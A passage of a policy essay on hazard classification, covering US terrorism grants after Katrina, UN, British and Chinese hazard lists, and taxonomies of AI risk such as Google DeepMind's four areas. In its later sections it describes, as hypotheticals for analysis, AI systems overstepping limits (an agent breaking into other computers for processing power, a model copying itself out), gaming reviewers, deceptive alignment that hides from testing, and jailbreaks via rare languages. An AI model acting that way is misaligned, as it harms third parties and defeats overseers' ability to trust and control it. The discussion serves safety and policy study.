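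The focus on terrorism better explains FEMA's weakness, and the Secretary of Homeland Security said that most of the response problems were in FEMA. The agency lost experienced staff after the attacks and again after it joined DHS, and other parts of the department took over most of its preparedness work. History News Network reports that DHS had also moved $77.9 million from FEMA's budget to other programmes by mid-2005.

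But FEMA was declining before September 2001. The Bush administration had already cancelled Project Impact, Witt's programme for helping communities reduce their risks, though Birkland concedes there was little data to show it worked. In the SSRC essay, Tierney calls Witt's years an "anomaly", after which FEMA went back to business as usual. She says the federal government had underfunded preparedness before DHS existed, though the cuts got much worse afterwards.

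Birkland seems to hold two views of Katrina. Early in the article he accepts that the storm might have overwhelmed any authority, including the better FEMA of the 1990s, but later he describes the damage, the deaths and the confused response as the predicted results of mistakes in federal planning after 2001. The earlier view is easier to defend. The focus on terrorism probably made the federal response slower and weaker, but neither he nor Tierney estimates by how much.

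The response to Hurricane Katrina is stronger evidence against demoting a disaster agency than against having a separate class for terrorism, because Congress could have funded terrorism separately and still left FEMA independent, with its staff and its access to the president. The two decisions were connected, though, because treating terrorism as a different kind of problem gave DHS a reason to move preparedness work out of FEMA. Congress returned that work to FEMA in 2006.

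### The case for treating terrorism separately

The best argument for a separate class is still that terrorists, unlike storms, adapt to defences. Suppose a city can afford to protect only one of two railway stations, which are equally busy and equally likely to flood. A flood wall around one would halve the expected deaths from flooding. But if a terrorist group wants to bomb a station and can see which one has guards, guarding one might save nobody, because the group can bomb the other.

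The planner can use past records to add up the expected flood deaths at the two stations, because a wall at one does not change the chance of a flood at the other. But the chance of an attack on each station depends on what the planner does at both, so the planner should consider the worst attack the group could still carry out.

Past attacks may also be too rare to give useful frequencies. DHS officials told GAO that they had long experience, actuarial data, and geographical and seasonal patterns for natural disasters, but none of these for terrorism. They therefore chose to plan around the consequences of an attack instead of its probability. This is reasonable because a country needs to prepare for nuclear terrorism before it has a record of such attacks. But it also makes the spending hard to limit, because someone can always imagine a worse attack.

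Some data on terrorism risk do exist. Birkland points out that the past behaviour of terrorist groups suggests that New York and Washington are at more risk than Boise or Des Moines. Some attackers also can't switch targets easily because they lack the time, money or skill, and a guard may deter an attacker completely or catch one.

Intent also creates a chance to stop the harm early. A terrorist group has to recruit people, buy materials and communicate, and each step can leave traces for the police to find. A hurricane involves no such preparations. This is why GAO assigned the prevention of terrorism mainly to intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which collect information about people, share it and act on it before a crime. Few emergency managers have the legal powers or training to do that, so an all-hazards agency in charge of prevention would probably do it badly.

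Intent can change the response too, though less often. Some attackers set a second bomb to kill the people who come to help. Officials from five of the departments the auditors visited had developed protocols for entering a scene where there might be a second bomb. Firefighters have always had to watch for further explosions and collapsing buildings, but a second explosion is more likely to kill them if someone has aimed it at them.

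Finally, DHS could argue that it was filling the largest gaps. Officials from twelve departments told GAO that radiological and biological attacks were among the events for which they were least prepared. A fire department that already knows how to deal with floods may benefit more from an extra million dollars if it spends the money on something it has never handled. But this argument assumes that responders were ready for natural disasters, and Katrina, seven weeks after GAO's report, showed that they were not ready for a very large one.

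These arguments mostly support separating terrorism from other hazards in prevention and protection. They support separating it in response much less, because a terrorist group cannot get around a city's hospitals by changing its target. This fits GAO's table, where all 21 response capabilities apply to all hazards.

Of the roughly $2.4 billion for terrorism programmes in 2005, only $400 million was in the programme dedicated to prevention. The two larger programmes also covered preparing for attacks and responding to them, and in 2004 states and cities planned to spend about three-quarters of the money from those two programmes on equipment. Some of the equipment may have helped to prevent attacks, as radiation detectors can, but much of the terrorism budget paid for work where the case for treating terrorism as a separate class of hazard is weak.

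### Federal preparedness grants in 2025 and 2026

The United States still has separate grants for terrorism, but they dominate emergency funding less than they once did. The largest is the Homeland Security Grant Program. According to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), it offers $1.064 billion, including $394 million for states, $584 million for high-risk cities and $86 million for security at land and water borders. A spending minimum has replaced the old police programme for preventing attacks, and states must now spend at least 35% of their state and city grants on that kind of work.

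FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program* (2026) offers $337 million in all-hazards funding, which recipients must supplement with their own money. FEMA also awarded $648 million to fire departments and other first responder organizations, as Carey reported in October in *FEMA awards $648M to over 1,600 fire departments, first responder organizations* (2026). The table compares these amounts with GAO's figures for 2005, in millions of dollars and without adjusting for inflation.

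| Programme | Group | 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, high-risk cities and police prevention | Terrorism | 2,385 | 979 |
| Emergency Management Performance Grant | All hazards | 180 | 337 |
| Grants to fire departments | All hazards | 715 | 648 |

The two groups are now about equal by this count, but terrorism still receives more by a wider one. HSToday's *FEMA Announces $1.5B to Empower Communities to Prevent Terrorism* describes seven terrorism-focused programmes that FEMA opened in June 2026. Besides the Homeland Security Grant Program, they include $300 million for houses of worship and other nonprofit organisations, $95 million for ports and $88 million for public transport. Together the seven total almost $1.6 billion. The two all-hazards programmes in the table total about $1 billion, and FEMA (2026) offered another $83 million for building and equipping emergency operations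 centres, the kind of project for which Shelby County once could not get a grant.

Separate programmes fund work to reduce disaster damage in advance. FEMA (2026) announced $1 billion in May for one of them, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities. Including it would put non-terrorism spending ahead, so which kind of hazard gets more money depends on which programmes one counts.

Under the notice that DHS published in June 2026, every state and city project needs a clear connection to terrorism, but it may still help with other disasters too. A county that mainly worries about tornadoes can buy a warning system if it can explain how the system would help in an attack.

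Terrorism preparedness has also come to include more activities. In August 2025, FEMA (2025) announced revised priorities for its grants, including border and election security. For 2026, states and cities must spend at least 10% of their grant money to support border enforcement, which includes cooperation with immigration authorities, and at least 3% on election security. DHS also withholds 20% of each award until the recipient proves that it has met a list of election requirements. One requirement is to check the citizenship of everyone on the state's voter roll, which DHS justifies in the notice as closing a weakness that terrorists or foreign actors could exploit.

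The same reasoning could cover many things, since an official can imagine an attacker behind almost any weakness. A class based on intent can therefore grow without any change in who is planning attacks. An all-hazards class can be just as vague, but to add something to it, an official must at least name a harm, not just a possible enemy.

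## Where United Nations, British and Chinese hazard lists place deliberate harm and AI

US grants depend on whether a project concerns terrorism, but governments also plan from longer lists of hazards. Each hazard on such a list is defined, often counted in statistics, and sometimes assigned to a department that has to prepare for it. The United Nations, Britain and China have each had to decide how far to separate attacks from accidents, and Britain and China also include AI in their lists.

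### Armed conflict in UN terminology

UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk reduction office, divides hazards into natural, anthropogenic (caused entirely or mostly by people) and socionatural (a mix of the two). Its definition of a hazard is broad enough to cover a war, but under an attached note the anthropogenic class excludes armed conflicts and other "situations of social instability or tension" that come under international humanitarian law and national legislation.

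This exclusion depends on which laws apply, and only indirectly on intent. An employee who sabotages a chemical tank in peacetime intends damage but is not taking part in an armed conflict, so the note does not clearly exclude the sabotage.

UN agencies discussed the problem while governments were still negotiating the glossary. In *Alternative Classification Schemes for Man-Made Hazards* (2016), the Inter-Agency Coordination Group on Industrial and Chemical Accidents warned that the ordinary words used to name hazards can exclude deliberate harm without anyone deciding to exclude it. Entries called "accident", "spill" or "leak" implicitly exclude sabotage and illegal dumping, so governments that report losses under those names may leave out the deliberate cases. The group also noted general agreement that war and terrorism fell outside the Sendai Framework, the 2015 UN agreement on reducing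 disaster risk.

Existing databases already differed in how they treated deliberate harm. EM-DAT, which serves academics and aid organisations, files technological disasters under three kinds of "accident", and the group took this to mean that it excludes terrorism and sabotage. Sigma, run by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, counts bombings and mass shootings but not war. The two databases could therefore give different death tolls for explosions even if both had perfect records.

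One of the group's proposals was a table with a row for each hazard, such as fire or chemical contamination, and a column for each trigger, such as design error, human error, poor maintenance or social grievances. It also had a column for unknown triggers, so officials could have recorded a disaster before settling its cause. They could have entered the Bhopal leak at once as chemical contamination with an unknown trigger, then changed the column if investigators ever agreed. The group admitted that countries might not report triggers consistently, especially for disasters with several causes. The sample table also had no column for malice, so sabotage would have been recorded under "social grievances" or "other".

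### Attacks and faults among the UN's 281 hazards

UNDRR then worked with the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, to write a standard list. The first edition of their Hazard Information Profiles had 302 hazards. The current one has 281, in eight types, according to UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025). Each profile defines the hazard and describes its science and causes, the damage it does and how people manage it.

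The UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) gives three tests for inclusion. A hazard must be able to affect a community, have a measurable place and time, and be something people can act against both before and after it strikes. The update leaves out underlying causes, such as climate change, and complex human activities in which a single hazard was hard to identify.

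The list includes armed conflict, despite the note in the glossary. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) has nine societal hazards, including international armed conflict, non-international armed conflict, civil unrest and violence. Terrorism has no separate entry. An official could record a terrorist bombing under "violence" or, among the fifty technological hazards, under "explosion". If two countries chose differently, their figures for both hazards would not be comparable.

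Most technological entries name what burns, leaks, collapses or stops working and leave the motive open, so a dam failure counts whether it follows neglect or a bomb. The five transport entries all have the word "accident" in their names, so a deliberate train derailment has no obvious place among them. Bhopal would be easier to place, because a new chemical entry for toxic gases covers methyl isocyanate whether someone let the water in by accident or on purpose.

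In 2025 the editors removed several distinctions based on how a hazard starts. The first edition had four entries for tsunamis, separating those set off by earthquakes, volcanoes, landslides and other causes. The editors merged them because, for users of the list, a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts whatever triggers it. They also merged the earthquake entries, so one profile now covers natural earthquakes and those that people cause by filling reservoirs or extracting gas. Quarantelli had made much the same argument about planning.

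The cyber entries went the other way. The first edition had eight, and some of them described faults, such as misconfigured software, incompatible systems and outages. The editors kept malware, data breaches and cyberbullying. They replaced the other five with four kinds of attack:

- advanced persistent threats, in which intruders stay hidden in a network for a long time
- denial of service, in which attackers flood a system with traffic until it stops working
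- supply chain attacks, which reach a target through one of its suppliers
- social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access

Of the seven cyber hazards now on the list, only a data breach could easily be an accident. A hospital that loses its computers has the same problem whether a hacker or a careless engineer shut them down, so the reason for merging the tsunamis would also have justified an entry for outages, whether deliberate or accidental. One defence of the change is that each technique needs its own precautions, since a filter that blocks floods of traffic does not stop a deceptive email. That defence would also support an entry for misconfigured software, which needs its own precautions too.

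Faults still appear elsewhere among the technological hazards, as power outages, telecommunications failures and failures of critical infrastructure. Those entries would cover a software fault that cut off a city's electricity, but they fit less well when a fault corrupts patient records or blocks payments without causing a power outage.

A year later UNDRR helped to write a report that criticised this kind of imbalance. *When digital systems fail* (2026), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that cyber threats attract significant attention and recommends that governments recognise "non-intentional digital disruptions as a core risk". Its examples include a 2021 fire at a data centre site in Strasbourg, which disrupted about 3.6 million websites.

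The ITU report suggests that accidental failures are harder to manage partly because they are harder to see. Victims can usually tell when they have been attacked, whereas after an accident payments fail and nobody knows why. This is true of ransomware, because the attackers want to be paid, but the UN's own entry for advanced persistent threats describes intruders who stay hidden, so visibility is a poor way to separate attacks from accidents. The recommendation doesn't depend on that distinction, though, because the ITU's scenarios concern solar storms, heatwaves and broken cables, and a government could have good defences against hackers and still be unprepared for any of them.

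None of the 281 entries has AI in its name. Officials would have to record an AI failure under its effect, such as a power outage or a financial shock. The count of outages would be correct, but it would not show how many of them AI systems had caused. The 2025 edition includes diagrams of which hazards trigger which others, but they identify hazards by their numbers on the list, and AI failure has no number.

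AI as a whole would probably not qualify for an entry, for the same reason that climate change did not. A narrower hazard, such as the failure of an AI system that controls infrastructure, could pass all three tests. It would affect a community and happen at a definite place and time, and operators could test the system beforehand and switch to manual control afterwards. The editors' new numbering system lets them add a hazard to a group without renumbering the rest, and they recommend that future reviews look for emerging hazards.

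The omission matters because governments use the list to decide which hazards to consider. In the Maldives, officials and other groups matched local names for hazards to the UN's terms, used disaster statistics and projections to review which hazards concerned them, and drew on the results in the national disaster strategy for 2024–2030. UNDRR also uses the list to standardise hazard names in two systems, one where countries report progress under the Sendai Framework and one that tracks losses. Although a country can add AI to its own list, an official working through the UN's list would be reminded to consider phishing but not a malfunctioning AI system.

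### Attacks over two years and accidents over five in Britain

Britain's list is closer to a ranking. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding very unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from one to five.

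The register separates malicious risks from non-malicious ones. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office described malicious risks as threats from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". It grouped all the risks into nine themes, including terrorism, cyber, state threats, accidents and systems failures, and natural and environmental hazards. It acknowledged that several risks could fit more than one theme.

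As a result, the same service can appear more than once. The 2026 edition has separate entries for a cyberattack on water infrastructure and for its failure, and new entries for a cyberattack on data infrastructure and for other disruption to it. A non-malicious event can be rated as worse than an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials rated the impact of the data infrastructure attack as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths. The guide's chart puts the non-malicious disruption one step higher, at "significant".

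UK officials estimate the likelihood of non-malicious risks over the next five years but of malicious risks over only two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK Government's guide. The shorter period is reasonable, since forecasting what a terrorist group will do in five years is mostly guesswork. But using two periods makes it harder to "compare different threats accurately", which the guide's standard scales are meant to let people do.

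If an attack has the same chance of happening every year, and its chance over two years is *p*, then its chance over five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^2.5. The table shows how some malicious risks would score if officials assessed them over five years, as they do floods.

| Chance over two years | Band on the register's scale | Same risk over five years | Band on the register's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
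| 1.5% | 1–5% | 3.7% | 1–5% |
| 3% | 1–5% | 7.3% | 5–25% |
| 10% | 5–25% | 23.2% | 5–25% |
| 15% | 5–25% | 33.4% | Over 25% |

Some risks would move up a band and others would not, so a reader can't correct for the difference by adding one to every malicious score. The register has separate entries for deliberate disruption to space services, accidental disruption to them and severe space weather, and all three share a cell on the guide's chart. If each had a 10% chance over its own period, the deliberate disruption would have about a 5% chance in a given year, and the other two about 2% each. A business that treated the three as equally likely would underrate the deliberate disruption.

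The Government could publish annual chances beside the scores, though an annual figure would also suggest more knowledge of attackers' plans than officials have.

The Government uses a shorter period for malicious risks because they change quickly, but malice is only a rough guide to how quickly a risk changes. An AI accident is non-malicious, so it would get a five-year estimate, as storms and train crashes do. But the AI systems in use five years from now may have little in common with today's, so past failures would be a poor basis for the forecast. By the Government's own reasoning, AI accidents should be assessed over the shorter period, as attacks are.

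### AI as a chronic risk

Britain also separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, is a distinct event that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide's examples of chronic risks are climate change, resistance to antimicrobial drugs and the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

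The UK Government lists chronic risks separately. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them in seven themes and places the use and capability of AI under technology and cyber security, alongside cyber threats and the dominance of global technology companies. Officials assess these risks by a different method from the one they use for pandemics, so AI has no score that can be compared with a pandemic's.

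AI does affect the main register indirectly. Whenever officials update it, the department responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make that risk worse. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. When the minister Darren Jones presented the register to Parliament, he spoke of AI giving criminals new ways to attack. AI therefore comes up in discussions of acute risks mainly as a tool for people who mean harm.

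In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) answered a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He did not promise that it would, but said that the existing register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. The next edition came out five months later. The new entries that the guide describes include a "digital resilience failure" based on the global IT outage of July 2024, but no AI failure.

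Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or trust in news, but less sense for an AI system that disables a hospital network in an afternoon, which is acute by the Government's own definition. The Government applies the label to the technology, although the distinction between acute and chronic is about events. It handles climate change better, listing it as a chronic risk but giving the heatwaves and floods it worsens their own acute entries.

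The choice of list has practical effects. The UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) states that each catastrophic risk has an internal plan that divides the work between the Cabinet Office and a lead department. Jarvis did not say whether the scenarios in the science department's register have such plans.

The Government has a good reply to the complaint that AI is missing. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the classified assessment does not try to capture every risk, but picks a representative range as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning for the consequences that many risks share. On this view, a blackout plan also works for a blackout caused by an AI system, so a separate entry would add little. But like Quarantelli's generic planning, this approach does little for prevention, because a plan for restoring electricity does not make anyone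 responsible for testing the AI system before it is used on the grid.

### China's emergency classes and its guidelines for generative AI

China's Emergency Response Law sorts emergencies into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents, and public security incidents such as terrorist attacks. The first three describe how the harm comes about, and the fourth mostly covers people acting against others or public order. All four go through the same stages, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

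In February 2025 the Chinese government issued a new national emergency plan, which listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The list also included earthquakes, infectious diseases and the security of network data. Two months later Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

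Zhang and colleagues conclude from the plan that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The plan is weak evidence for this. Infectious diseases range from seasonal flu to plague, so listing AI alongside them doesn't show how severe an AI incident officials expect. It doesn't show what kind they expect either, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security and could refer to accidents, attacks or both. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that China's current measures mostly target harmful content and security problems, and that its mechanisms for preparing for AI emergencies are underdeveloped.

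China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, circulated a draft guide to AI emergencies in December 2024 and issued the final version, *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), in September 2025. The guidelines are for companies that provide generative AI services, which produce text, images or other content. They apply the law's four stages to AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

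Some of the incidents require an attacker by definition. Zhang and colleagues mention cyberattacks carried out with AI, tampering with a model, and backdoors, which are hidden features that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular signal. Other incidents can be deliberate or accidental. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists content security breaches and data leaks, and Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) adds misinformation produced by AI. A propagandist can use a model to produce misinformation, but a model can also invent a false rumour about a bank without anyone intending it.

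The categories are a mixture partly because TC260 took them from a 2023 national standard for general cybersecurity incidents. That standard also has classes for equipment failures, staff who break operating rules and events beyond anyone's control. An AI failure without an attacker could go into one of these classes, but a model that pursues the wrong aim on working equipment fits them awkwardly.

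Severity depends on consequences. According to MLex, the criteria include the importance of the affected services and data and the seriousness of business losses. Digital Policy Alert reports that the draft named four levels, particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, and attached management measures to each. An attack and an accident that did the same damage should therefore get the same level. This is sensible because responders can judge the damage before they know the cause, but it gives little weight to near misses. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing for a week might be the most alarming incident of the year, yet it would have caused almost no losses.

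Elsewhere in Chinese policy, TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, written with the national computer emergency team, does discuss the loss of human control. Its September 2025 update made preventing that loss a governing principle.

### A serious AI failure that nobody intended

An AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity network could cause a blackout without anyone attacking it or wanting the blackout. If its operators reward it for keeping equipment from overloading, it might do so by cutting off several cities for three days.

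Under the UN list, officials would record a power outage. The international statistics would include the deaths and losses but would not distinguish the outage from one caused by a fallen power line. In Britain, the blackout would match a risk that already has a score, and existing preparations for power cuts would apply. Whether the estimate of its likelihood took AI into account would depend on how thoroughly the responsible department had considered chronic risks. In China, the blackout would probably count as an accident under the emergency law. The generative AI guidelines might not apply, because software that balances a grid is not necessarily a generative AI service.

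The United Nations, Britain and China would all respond to the blackout mainly according to its consequences, which is enough to get generators to hospitals but not to prevent a second blackout. Another could happen because engineers following an ordinary plan for restoring power might put the same AI system back in charge, and operators elsewhere might be running copies of it. To prevent this, someone has to know that the AI system caused the failure and have the authority to switch off the other copies.

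The lists would treat a different unintended failure as an attack. Suppose an AI agent, told to finish a large calculation, breaks into other companies' computers to get more processing power. This resembles the loss of control that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which an AI system evades its creators and acquires resources. The break-in would fit the UN's entry for malware or for advanced persistent threats, and the Chinese guidelines' category for cyberattacks. The British register would be harder to apply. Its closest entry is "cyberattack", but officials estimate that risk over two years assuming that someone hostile is behind it, and an agent seeking processing power is not obviously a malign actor who seeks to do harm.

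Cyber hazard classes describe techniques that, until recently, only people used. They therefore cover a misaligned AI system that behaves like a hacker, but not one that does damage through the controls its operators gave it. Security teams would respond reasonably well to a break-in, because they would isolate the infected machines and fix the vulnerabilities whoever was responsible. No comparable team is ready to respond to a blackout that an AI system causes through the controls it was given. Of the three, Britain could most easily add this missing hazard, because one department's register already includes loss-of-control scenarios and another's has a method for scoring acute risks.

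## Dividing AI risks into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risk

For years, AI researchers usually divided risks into two classes, misuse and accidents. Misuse covered people who used AI to do harm, and accidents covered AI systems that behaved in ways nobody intended. An AI system that blacked out several cities to protect the grid's equipment would have counted as an accident. The accident class was broad because it included both misaligned systems and systems that only lacked information.

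### What the split between misuse and accident left out

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted misuse and accidents as classes but argued that they draw attention to the last step before the harm. Someone studying misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or deny them access to the technology, while someone studying accidents asks how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Both look for one person whose behaviour could have prevented the harm, and sometimes there is no such person. A skier may set off an avalanche, but if the slope was so steep that something else would have set it off later, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became that steep.

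Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective and applied it in two directions. One is that AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to find, a country that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could then start without anyone misusing an AI system or any system failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this is, but they compared it with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, though historians still argue about how much that contributed to the First World War.

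In the other direction, existing pressures change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

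The Uber crash is good evidence that incentives matter, but it doesn't show that structural risk needs a class of its own. If one manager had insisted on keeping the emergency braking system on, the victim might have lived. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. The nuclear example makes a better case for a third class, because it involves neither misuse nor a malfunction.

The structural perspective also suggests different remedies. A government might know that an autonomous weapon is prone to accidents and deploy it anyway because its rivals have faster weapons. More careful engineers would not remove that pressure, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted countries to develop shared norms and institutions. They also wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers studying AI risk.

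### Does the word "accident" excuse negligence?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to both terms. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, as he would expect with any unregulated technology that can greatly harm outsiders. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an accident would absolve the people responsible, because the word suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. He also considers "misuse" wrong, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

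Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on AI safety, replied that the words suggest almost the opposite to him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when developers have incentives not to be.

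Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. Olivier Coutu, another commenter, wrote that people who work on road safety are giving up the word "accident", which he thinks suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident used the word and still assigned plenty of blame. Seb Farquhar noticed that the two sides could agree on the facts, since a disaster can be unintended and still result from negligence.

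One commenter, Evan Murphy, proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger thought this would backfire, because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the risk didn't involve them. It would also shift attention from the AI system to the developers' state of mind. His objection is strongest for planning, because a safety team that used the label in advance would have to predict its own misconduct, whereas a court can judge recklessness afterwards from documents and witnesses.

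Byrnes also argued that the distinction helps newcomers. When they hear that AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume that somebody would have to want it to, and a word for the other possibility helps to correct them. Krueger agreed that it is worth pointing out that AI can get out of control, but he thought the distinction gave people a poor framework for understanding the risk. He later added that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed with him about that.

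This leaves less disagreement than Krueger's title suggests. Whether anyone wanted a harm and whether someone should have prevented it are separate questions. At Bhopal, for instance, somebody was responsible for the broken safeguards even if a saboteur let the water in. An incident record could have a separate entry for each question, since one label can't cover both.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

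Shah and Dafoe both worked on Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah and colleagues kept misuse as a category, made structural risk a separate area, and divided accidents by whether the AI system knew it was causing harm.

| Area | Definition | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The developer does not want the harm, but a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm" | The user is an adversary |
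| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI system is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

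Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. They count a harm as misalignment if it happens for an "intrinsic reason", one present in the AI system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the reason it did harm lies outside the system. But it is misalignment if a model that assesses loan applications marks people down for belonging to a minority. The model may be unable to state the reason, but researchers could in principle find it in the model's internal workings.

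The company's public summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), calls mistakes "accidents" and uses a different definition of misalignment, under which an AI system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that differs from what people intended. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) Its example is a system asked to book cinema tickets that hacks the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. The two definitions often agree, but the loan model could do harm for an intrinsic reason without pursuing any goal of its own.

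Shah and colleagues sort by who has bad intent, not by subjects such as hacking or loss of control, because they want to group harms that call for "similar mitigation strategies". Their argument relies on four premises:

1. Similar measures work against all the harms in an area.
2. Harms in different areas need different measures.
3. Developers can tell which area a risk belongs to.
4. Measures against the harms in one area do not make another area much worse.

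Misuse fits well with the premise that risks in the same area call for similar measures. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, restrict it to approved users, monitor what people ask for, and stop thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). These measures help against both a hacker and someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

Misalignment fits less well, because it includes both the biased loan model and what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Auditors can find the loan model's bias by comparing its decisions about different groups, but a deceptively aligned system might behave well whenever someone was testing it.

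Structural risks hardly fit this division. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that each one often needs its own approach, so by their own standard these risks are not really a group. They are alike mainly in that an AI developer cannot fix them alone.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it part of the defence against malicious users. Neither this training nor checking who the users are helps when the model itself is the adversary. To prevent misalignment, Shah and colleagues want people to judge the model's outputs more accurately, with help from other AI systems, and to use those judgements in training. In case this fails, their second line of defence treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and relies on access control and monitoring, which are also among their measures against misuse. Measures against misuse and misalignment therefore differ more in how developers train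 the model than in how they contain it.

A single incident can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe a coding model that is rewarded for getting its code accepted and learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Suppose a contractor discovers this flaw and words his requests so that the model leaves a security hole in a bank's software. This is misuse because the contractor meant to do harm, and misalignment because the model wrote bad code for a reason its designers would reject. The developer has reason to ban the contractor, who could look for another flaw, and to retrain the model, because someone else could exploit the existing flaw.

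Such mixtures may be common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. Someone who gets help with a weapon this way is misusing the model. But the model failed to refuse because of a gap in its training, which seems to meet Shah and colleagues' broad definition of misalignment. By that reasoning, many successful attempts to get past safeguards with prompts count as both misuse and misalignment.

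Shah and colleagues accept that their four areas overlap and don't cover every risk, and they say the areas are "not a categorization". They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they recommend using measures against both misalignment and misuse. This is sensible advice for a safety team, which can use the four areas as a checklist and apply more than one. It is less useful to an official who has to assign each incident to a single area, because Shah and colleagues give no rule for which area takes priority.

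Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One reason to expect this is that a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so even when the user is a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches to alignment could avoid the problem in principle. They also recommend making systems more robust, controlling them even if they might be misaligned, and above all governing them well.

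Google DeepMind's approach to mistakes has a similar conflict. Shah and colleagues think mistakes happen because a system lacks ability or information, so one of their main remedies is to make AI more capable. But they also list growing capability as one of three factors that together produce deceptive alignment, and a more capable model is more useful to criminals. If a company gave each area to a separate team, one team's success could make the other teams' work harder.

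The four areas therefore work better as prompts for a developer's safety plan than as separate categories of harm. Shah and colleagues set structural risks and mistakes aside and spend most of the paper on misuse and misalignment. They argue that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm, because defences that can withstand an attacker should usually withstand an error, and ordinary safety engineering can deal with much of the rest. They make exceptions for AI that develops a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and for military uses, where competition may lead people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes.

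The Uber crash is a problem for this argument. The emergency brake was ordinary safety engineering, and engineers switched it off because of competition between companies, not armies. Shah and colleagues do say the precautions have to continue, but whether they continue depends on the structural pressures that the paper leaves out.

### Whose intent counts?

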